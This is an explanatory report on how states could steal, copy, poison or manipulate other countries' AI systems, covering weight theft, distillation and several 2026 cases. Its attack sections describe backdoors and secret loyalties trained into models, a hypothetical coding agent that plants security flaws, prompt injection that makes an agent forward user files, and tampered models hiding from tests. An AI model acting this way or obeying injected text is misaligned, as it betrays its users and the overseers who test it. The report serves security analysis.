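# State operations against other countries' AI systems and training pipelines

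## How an AI system is built, and where a state could interfere

State operations against AI are actions that a government carries out, directs or knowingly supports to steal, copy, corrupt, damage or manipulate another country's AI systems. The target can be a finished model, the data and computers used to make it, or the people who build and run it. Many of these operations are ordinary espionage or sabotage, such as recruiting an engineer or breaking into a network. Some depend on how modern AI works. It learns its behaviour from enormous collections of text written by other people, and it receives its instructions through the same channel as the material it is given to read.

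Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments also increasingly depend on such systems. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study for the think tank IAPS, reports that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. A rival state could gain by acquiring such a system, slowing it down, or secretly changing how it behaves. What the rival can do depends on when in the system's life it gains access.

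### From raw data to a working product

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. No engineer writes down the rules the model ends up following, which makes tampering hard to detect. Security tools can flag a changed line of code, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, but a behavior planted through the training data is spread across the weights and leaves no obvious trace. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

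The data, code, computers and staff that produce those weights make up the training pipeline, which starts with data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act by the company behind ChatGPT, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, OpenAI's own web crawler, private datasets, people's use of ChatGPT and Codex (subject to their privacy settings), paid professionals, and earlier OpenAI models that generated practice material. Some of these sources are more exposed than others, because anyone can publish a web page but very few people can access a contractor's files. A rival state might want to steal the private datasets or the filters that decide what gets in. It might also try data poisoning, which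 means placing material in the training data to change what the trained model does. Data collection can continue until a few weeks before release. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date of collection for a model that it put on the EU market on 3 September.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict each successive token in the data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no consistent manner. Some developers own the machines and others rent them, so the data centre may belong to a company the public doesn't associate with the model. At this stage, a state could steal training code or saved copies of the partly trained weights. It could also damage the chips or the power supply, or introduce faults into the training software that waste months of work. Banerjee and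 Aarne leave that last possibility outside their study but call it quite plausible, especially during an intense arms race between the US and China. After physical damage, the victim would lose time and machines, but existing weights would survive wherever someone had kept a copy.

Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. Developers show the base model examples of good answers, reward it for the kinds of output that human raters prefer, and set it tasks such as mathematics where software can check the result. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, made by the US developer Anthropic, describes hired crowd workers who compare answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The datasets are much smaller than in pre-training and mostly private, so an attacker would usually need an insider or a way into the company's network, but would gain more direct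 influence over how the model acts. Banerjee and Aarne think it likely that developers vet this material less rigorously than the public web because they are mainly concerned about outsiders.

Developers also test the model during training, taking snapshots and measuring what each can do and how it misbehaves. The test records would be useful to a rival because they list the model's known weaknesses and reveal what the developer looks for. Even honest testing has limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that model was not known to have been tampered with. Someone who had tampered with a model and knew the tests would have good reason to keep the change from showing up in them.

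Finally, the developer deploys the model by connecting it to other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, which have included GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. A system that can take actions with tools, such as reading pages, running code or sending messages, is an agent. A state can interfere at this stage without access to the pipeline. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's classification of attacks, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to one feature of their design, which is that data and instructions arrive together. An agent can therefore treat a sentence on a web page as a command, which is called prompt injection. A state could also overload the service, replace the weights on the developer's servers with altered ones, or ask the model many questions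 and train its own model on the answers. This last practice, called distillation, was the subject of a US government advisory in September 2026.

Deployment also feeds back into the first stage, because developers train new models on conversations with users and on material written by current models. A corrupted model might pass some of its corruption on to later models, although how much would survive filtering and training is an open question.

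### Stealing, tampering, destroying

Computer security has standard terms for what an attacker can violate. The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* defines confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and availability as "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". These terms are mostly simple to apply to AI. Stealing weights violates confidentiality, and wrecking a data centre violates availability. Poisoning data or altering a model violates integrity, which for an AI system amounts to freedom from secret or unauthorised modification. The statute also counts the destruction of information under integrity, so wiping a training dataset would violate both integrity and availability.

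Distillation is harder to classify. The developer sells the answers and the weights never leave its computers, but a rival that trains a model on those answers can copy abilities the developer wanted to keep to itself. Vassilev and colleagues classify the reconstruction of a model through queries as a breach of privacy, their name for the confidentiality group, and distillation seems to fit best there too. They also add a category that the older scheme lacks, misuse, which covers getting around the limits an owner has placed on a system. State hackers who coax a rival country's chatbot into writing malicious code are misusing it as a tool against another target.

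Banerjee and Aarne argue that the three properties get very unequal attention, with integrity neglected. Companies look after availability because outages cost money, and theft of weights has at least prompted detailed security guidance. The two are arguing for integrity research and may overstate their case a little. They are surely too relaxed about availability, at least where states are concerned. Companies buy spare servers to avoid losing revenue, but the same motive does not lead them to protect against explosives, and no ordinary service contract covers risks like the strikes on Yandex, the Russian technology company.

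It also helps to sort operations by what the attacker is after.

Espionage takes information and leaves the target working. An engineer on a foreign service's payroll who copies out training code is committing it.

Sabotage makes the target work worse or stop working. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the US and Israel. It altered the settings of Iranian centrifuges until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Banerjee, who mentions the case in a separate essay, knows of few other public examples and suspects that the most successful ones never came to light. In AI, model sabotage is tampering that makes a model less capable or less reliable. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for deterrence between rival states, relies on the threat of sabotage.

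Subversion leaves the target working but makes it serve someone else. Banerjee and Aarne open their study with a hypothetical case set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives corrupt a popular coding agent so that it writes subtle security flaws into American software but behaves normally elsewhere. Hidden behaviour like this, triggered by a particular signal, is called a backdoor. Subversion can also produce a steady political bias or a secret loyalty, which is a lasting disposition to advance someone's interests that needs no signal.

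Manipulation changes a model's behavior through what it reads, without changing its weights. For example, an instruction planted in a web page can make an agent forward its user's files, but the same agent will behave normally on the next page.

These categories describe an intruder's aims, which a defender can rarely see. An intruder who has reached the training servers could copy, spoil or corrupt the weights, and when the company discovers the intrusion, it may have no way to tell which the intruder intended.

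### Whose operation it is, and how anyone knows

When hackers copy the weights of a foreign company's model, the theft is a state operation if their government ordered, directed or supported it. A government orders a theft when it uses its own intelligence officers, directs one when it gives instructions to contractors or a criminal group, and supports one when it knowingly supplies money, tools or protection to hackers who chose their own target. If the government only knew about the hackers, or tolerated them by choosing not to stop them when it could have, it would be wrong to say that the state stole the model.

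The weaker relations matter a lot in AI because private firms have their own reasons to want a competitor's work. A company's home country is poor evidence that its government asked for anything. Insiders present the same difficulty. Banerjee and Aarne note that an employee who abuses access might be a foreign recruit, an idealist or someone with a grudge. Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation and for whom, and technical traces alone may identify who carried it out without showing whom they were working for.

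Public knowledge of these operations comes in several grades:

- A state openly claims the act. This is good evidence of responsibility and poorer evidence of effect, since governments exaggerate their successes.
- A government or a court formally attributes the act to a state. Officials put their names to the charge, though they often keep the underlying intelligence secret.
- Researchers, companies or journalists report it. Quality varies enormously, and a report that lays out its technical evidence can be more convincing than a bare official accusation.
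- Experimenters have shown that it can work. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, trained backdoors into models of their own and found that these could survive standard safety training. No state figures in that result.
- It is hypothetical, like the coding agent of 2028.

The most common mistake in discussions of this subject is to claim more than the evidence supports. An experiment shows that an attack is possible under the experiment's conditions, but showing that a government has tried it requires a different kind of evidence.

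### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Alignment safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and tests that developers use to keep a model acting as they intend. Their location matters as much as their quality. Some are in the model's weights, or "baked into the model parameters", as Bengio and colleagues put it. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or train the model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to talk the model into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

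Other safeguards are in the software and the organisation around the model. Filters called classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs. Monitors read an agent's written reasoning and can stop the agent partway through a task. Staff look for patterns of abuse and close accounts, and OpenAI sets stricter limits for users whom it rates as higher risk. Some classifiers examine the model's internal computations while it runs, but they are still separate components, and a copy of the weights need not include them. Developers also run tests to learn about the model, but these belong to neither group of safeguards because they don't restrain it.

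Two Anthropic products show the division clearly. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable, the public version, adds classifiers that detect subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and in Anthropic's apps a request that triggers a classifier goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable therefore scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos, which only vetted partners may use, scores far higher. That gap comes entirely from components outside the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, released in September, describes the same arrangement.

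In another example from the June card, Anthropic found that the new model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by rewriting the standing instructions that its own app gives the model, and left retraining for future releases. The fix reached users of the app, but it would not have reached anyone running a copy of the weights without those instructions.

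The safeguards a state faces depend on where it enters the system. Corrupted post-training data can weaken a model's trained refusals, but the filters around the model keep working. An intruder in the deployment software could switch off the filters without changing the weights. A thief who steals the weights also gets the trained refusals and can try to remove them by further training, but the developer's filters, monitoring and power to close accounts no longer apply.

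## Theft of model weights

Stolen model weights are a finished product, ready to run, whereas someone who steals the blueprints of a jet engine still has to build the engine.

Weights are also small for what they cost to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the first systematic framework for protecting them, from the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. GPT-4's weights probably take up a few terabytes, which would fit on a handful of ordinary hard drives. Copying leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing, and the owner can't get the weights back because no court order or software update will reach the thief's copies. By 2024, RAND counted one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. Neither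 leak has any known link to a government.

### What the thief still needs

According to RAND, a thief needs only two things besides the weights to use a stolen model, which are computing power and the model's architecture. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens in 2024. That is trivial for one user, but a government running many thousands of agents at once would need data centres full of chips. The architecture is the arrangement of the network before training starts. RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights, since an engineer can memorise it and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

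Improving a stolen model takes more than the weights, which don't come with the training data, the training code or the engineers who know why earlier attempts failed. Stolen weights also become outdated quickly. Anthropic followed its June 2026 models with new versions in September, so a thief who had copied the June weights would have been a version behind within about three months.

Still, a stolen model can help the thief build a replacement, by writing code or through distillation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft could wipe out years of technological advantage. That seems plausible for a country that is far behind and short of the chips needed for training. A rival that trails by a few months would probably gain those months from one theft, plus whatever its engineers learned by taking the model apart.

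### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, security staff at AI companies and specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine groups, ranging from ordinary password theft through bribery and compromised suppliers to a military takeover of the site. They included a method if there was evidence that it had been used, if several experts said it had been used in secret, or if most of those who commented thought it was likely to emerge.

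"Securing AI Model Weights" sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each class as the protection needed to stop it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Commercial security products; a second login check for staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; logs of sensitive use; outside reviews |
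| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; a security team with experience of intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, except those in production use; eight independent layers of defence |

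The last two rows differ in how much priority a state gives the operation. RAND estimates that the top countries can each mount more than 100 standard operations a year but give top priority to only a handful. Eight of the 38 routes are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but open to states, so a company that has worried only about criminals may not have considered them.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved because some of the necessary equipment didn't exist. Its experts largely agreed about the bottom two levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The upper levels are therefore informed opinion about what should work, with no track record to check them against.

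### Where developers stand

Little public information exists about how far the companies have got in securing their weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is effectively RAND's SL3. Others have made no public security commitments. An SL3 commitment doesn't include withstanding a routine operation by a major intelligence service, let alone a top-priority one. Commitments are also much weaker evidence of security than audits. The companies have a legitimate reason for saying little because, as RAND accepts, they can't responsibly publish some details of their defences.

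In mid-2026, work on the top level still consisted of specifications and proposals. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) defines the attacker an SL5 system has to face as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public knowledge. In July, *AI Security Priorities* still ranked protecting weights from top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security, and proposed special hardware to hold the weights. RAND had called for something similar two years earlier.

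### The public cases

No government, court or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. As of December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* had identified no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft by anyone. It evidently excludes leaks like Meta's, but mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, such as an infiltration of Microsoft's email. Three cases that drew attention in 2026 do not concern weight theft.

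Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said that he began taking confidential files in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the files ran to thousands of pages and covered chip designs and the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Published accounts of the files do not mention model weights. In 2023 Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large models. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government, according to Business Today (2026).

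In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice's announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, said the theft was for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. On 20 August, however, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

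The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Ding was also fined $25,000 according to Business Today, or $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

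On the evidence the court accepted, Ding stole to build a company, and calling the theft a Chinese state operation goes too far. The sanctions don't change that, because the government can impose them without proving Ding's intent to a jury. The case shows that an insider whose methods the judge thought feeble could still get thousands of pages out of Google. It also shows that weights aren't the only thing worth taking, because chip designs and training infrastructure are most of what someone who stole only weights would still lack.

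In the second case, prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room that he had no permission to enter. The company found the device on 30 September 2026, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to the Associated Press' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). On 6 November he pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news story drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*.

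The evidence of a link to the Saudi state is suggestive but contested. Prosecutors say that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture, and that a Saudi military official booked and paid for the flight on which his wife and son left the US the day after his arrest. His lawyers say that the official is the wife's brother-in-law, and that the family had bought one-way tickets for a long-planned parental leave more than two weeks before the alleged bugging. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a government, and *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that they have not said what the recordings were for. The messages and plane tickets might look much the same whether he was seeking a job in Riyadh or working for Saudi intelligence. If the accusation is true, somebody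 wanted to know what OpenAI's leaders were saying in private, but recording those conversations would not have given them the model.

In the third case, which involved no foreign suspect, the security startup Cathedral reported in October 2026 that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under twelve hours, through flaws in other companies' software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), a Peruvian account of reporting by the *Washington Post*. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to IT, sales and personnel systems and did not compromise weights, source code or users' conversations. It also said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off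 access the same day, and that Cathedral had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security.

Anthropic is probably right about the exaggeration, at least where weights are concerned. A company can store its salary records and its models separately, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that Cathedral's agents got from the records to the models. But the speed is worrying, because a small company did this in half a day with automated agents. Salary data and private messages are also useful to a foreign service looking for someone to recruit.

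The lack of a confirmed theft offers some reassurance, but not much. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by such attackers go undiscovered for years. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to use it without revealing the theft.

### Is theft inevitable?

Pessimists argue that attackers will probably succeed eventually, because the defender has to close every route, while the attacker needs only one and can keep trying. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In RAND's view, moreover, no one could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

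But attempts are not independent, because a failed one can alert the defender, who then fixes the weakness. A state also has to weigh the risk of exposing methods that it uses elsewhere. RAND's estimates of how feasible each route is assume a victim with the defences of an average technology company (SL1), and they count an attack as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if he never gets them. The estimates therefore don't measure the chance of stealing weights from a well-defended AI company.

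A company can also make theft harder by restricting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. This is practical because the weights are far larger than a normal chatbot answer, and hardly anyone who uses a model needs to read the whole file. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, which gives the monitoring team time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate use, while others said they would be both ineffective and very disruptive. Even a perfect limit would not protect a second, less secure copy stored elsewhere.

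Theft of a model's weights seems likely, though not inevitable, when a top cyber power makes that model a top priority, has years to work, and faces a company at SL3. Few models will ever attract that much effort. Delaying theft is also very valuable, because if a defence holds for eighteen months, the rest of the industry may have overtaken the model by the time it is stolen.

RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the thief is foreign. A company will find its weights much harder to protect if its own government hacks or raids domestic businesses. A state has no need to steal weights that a developer has published for anyone to download.

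### Models kept for internal use

The case for delaying theft is weakest when a developer never releases its model. A foreign government can pay for access to a public model and distil it. Stealing a model is more valuable when only the developer's staff can use it, because the government has neither option.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes as a primary use case "an AI lab approaching fully automated AI R&D", where a model is more valuable for speeding up research than for serving customers. If stolen, such a model could do some of the work of the engineers a thief normally lacks and help build its own successors, though the thief would still need a great many chips.

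An internal model should be easier for a defender to isolate, since it has no customers and RAND treats the need to serve customers online as one of the main obstacles to isolating weights. But researchers may want to run the model all day on the company's most sensitive code. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A company racing to automate its research will find the cut especially hard to make.

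Secrecy might protect a model if rivals never learned that it existed, but a company with thousands of employees would find that hard to ensure. Prosecutors say that executives discussed proprietary research in the bugged room at OpenAI. Secrecy would also make a theft harder for outsiders to detect. If a foreign laboratory suddenly produced a remarkably capable system, outsiders would have no public version of the stolen model to compare it with. Only the model's developer could make the comparison, and it might not disclose the result.

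## Copying a model through its answers

A company can copy a model already on sale without breaking in, by training its own model on the original's answers. This is distillation. Engineers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. The student may have a quite different design, but it learns to answer as the teacher would, at least on the kinds of question the copier asked.

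### What the student learns

Distillation, named in 2015, originally trained a student model on the teacher model's probabilities, not just its finished text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After the words "The doctor gave the patient", an ordinary document shows the student one continuation. A teacher that gives 40% to "antibiotics", 25% to "oxygen" and almost nothing to "trombones" also shows which other continuations are plausible. Training adjusts the student's weights to shrink the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The sum is zero only when both models assign the same probability to every token.

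Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough for that, as Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026). Copiers therefore work from text. The student learns to predict the teacher's answers token by token, as it earlier learned to predict web pages, but the answers are much better training material. A strong model's worked solution includes the steps as well as the result, and a student trained on enough such solutions can often apply similar steps to new problems. Many US developers hide their models' full reasoning to prevent this, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A copier can also have the teacher clean up training data or grade the student's attempts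 at hard tasks.

Much of the saving from copying a model comes from the fact that somebody else has already paid to train the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) estimates a student's performance from the computing used on student and teacher. It gives separate recipes for a teacher that already exists, as it does for a copier, and one that still needs training.

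*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an idea of how much of a model's ability distillation transfers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into a smaller model with 32 billion weights, the smaller model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. A distilled model with only 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9% and 33.8% on the same tests.

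### Permission, breach and theft

Much distillation is lawful and routine. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells customers a tool for this. Developers can also distil other companies' models when the owners allow it. The US company Thinking Machines used answers from Kimi K2.5, an open model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the early post-training of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

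Training a competing model on answers from Claude or GPT breaches their terms of use, but US companies have done this to each other too. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil one another. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a legal commentary, cites this testimony in arguing that distillation isn't theft. Copyright is a poor fit because a model's answers generally have no human author and the copier never sees the code. Reading answers doesn't in itself practise a patented method. Trade-secret law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, which is hard to claim for answers sold to anyone with an account.

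Sokhansanj accepts that the trade-secret argument would be stronger if copiers obtained a model's full private reasoning, but sees no evidence that they do. Two months later, US agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting reasoning, so that part of the argument now depends on disputed facts. The reasoning a model writes out on request may also differ from its private reasoning.

Copiers face more legal risk from how they gain access than from the copying itself. Breaking terms of use doesn't normally count as hacking under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but using false identities to get back in after a company has cut off access might. CNAS goes further and thinks some of the conduct probably breaks criminal laws, including those against wire fraud. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026)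 said that US companies had lobbied their government instead of suing because neither US nor Chinese law gave them a clear basis for a claim.

CNAS uses the term "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised, large-scale copying by a foreign adversary or anyone under its jurisdiction. A Californian company that used the same false accounts for the same purpose would fall outside this definition. The restriction makes sense for a paper on national security, but it means the term can't be used to judge whether Chinese companies behave worse than American ones.

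### The accusations of 2026

The developers went public first. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said technical records led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

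The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers, according to Just Security. Google disclosed a campaign of about 100,000 queries to Gemini but did not name a culprit, according to Lawfare. None of the three companies that Anthropic accused had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In April, a White House memo made a similar accusation. Its author, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, warned that copying let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

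On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber defence agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and called distillation the "critical core" of those companies' model development.

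| Company | Alleged period | Teachers named, among others | Students named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 | R1, V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models, GPT-5 | Qwen family |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | M2 |
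| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | None in particular; reasoning ability |

Some of these dates can't be right. The agencies themselves put R1's release in early 2025, and DeepSeek had released the original V3 in December 2024. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. DeepSeek couldn't have used any of them to train the original R1 or V3, and the last two came out after the alleged campaign ended in mid-2025. DeepSeek did keep releasing updated versions of V3 until December 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. Or they may have taken a list of every model that DeepSeek's staff ever queried and linked it to the company's two most famous products. Neither explanation would disprove the charge that DeepSeek copied American models, but most of the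 list is not evidence of how DeepSeek made the breakthrough that alarmed Washington.

The list for Moonshot is careless too. It includes the same model twice, as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and under its nickname, "Nano Banana". It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

The public evidence points to copying by Chinese companies, probably with their government's knowledge, but it does not establish a state operation. The agencies say that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered, directed or supported the copying. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present even awareness as an inference, without direct evidence of coordination. CNAS subtitles its report "China's Campaign to Extract American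 AI Capabilities" and suggests that similar methods at three companies might point to coordination, but the companies could also have bought access from the same resellers. CNAS also reports that China's armed forces have adopted DeepSeek's models, but a government can use a product without having directed how its maker built it.

China's Foreign Ministry rejected the advisory as unfounded accusations and smears, according to Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Musk's testimony gives some support to the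 charge of a double standard, but that charge doesn't answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts. Thinking Machines didn't need such accounts to learn from a Chinese model, because the model was open.

### Does copying explain China's pace?

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the American frontier with far less computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. If copying makes up for the difference in computing power, China's progress depends on access that US companies could take away. Otherwise, cutting off that access won't restore a large American lead.

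Some of the evidence that copying matters a lot concerns how much text was taken. Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had taken 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in each of 16 million exchanges. He thought this was enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, since his own team had used about 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of its open model Olmo 3. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange, and at 1,000 tokens each the total would be only 16 billion.

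CNAS overstates the comparison with DeepSeek. It claims that the extracted data, even divided among the three companies, would exceed the 6.4 billion tokens in the equivalent dataset for R1 "by orders of magnitude". An equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or roughly 8 to 21 times as much. But the shares weren't equal, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would yield 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens on Lambert's assumption, less than R1's dataset. Lambert considered DeepSeek's use of Claude negligible. Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own model, however, and DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI.

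CNAS also argues that well-run companies in a highly competitive market wouldn't copy models if it didn't benefit them. It quotes a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who urged Chinese companies to end "their reliance on shortcuts", and notes that China has few firms that pay experts to write training material. But copying can be useful without being essential, particularly if it is cheap. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils other companies' models, argues that Chinese developers copy because hiring experts is slow, expensive and annoying. China has plenty of experts, and a domestic industry supplying training material could grow quickly if the copying stopped. The lack of such an industry may therefore result from cheap copying, so it is weak evidence of what the companies could do without it.

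Beren's technical argument is that another model's answers are little use as training material for reinforcement learning, because a model at this stage attempts many problems and has to learn from its own successful attempts. Distilled answers help earlier, by giving the student enough skill to solve some problems. That help isn't essential, since DeepSeek trained an experimental version of R1 without any such examples and it worked, though less efficiently.

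Lambert agrees that copying matters less as reinforcement learning grows. In *How distillation is used today*, posted as natolambert, he says copying probably helps most when a developer enters a field where it has little experience. He also disputes a claim the agencies later made, that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. He thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have had any impact on K3, though it could help later models. Moonshot may well have collected the data and saved it for a successor.

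Chinese developers may also be good at their work. DeepSeek has invented techniques that save computing power, and knowledge spreads through published papers and engineers who change jobs. Epoch AI doubts that either factor could make up for a tenfold disadvantage, partly because American companies also invent techniques and read the same papers. It finds distillation the most convincing of the explanations it considers, but only tentatively guesses that copying narrows the gap several times over without closing it. Its best broad evidence is indirect. Olmo 3, for example, beat comparable open models using a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method.

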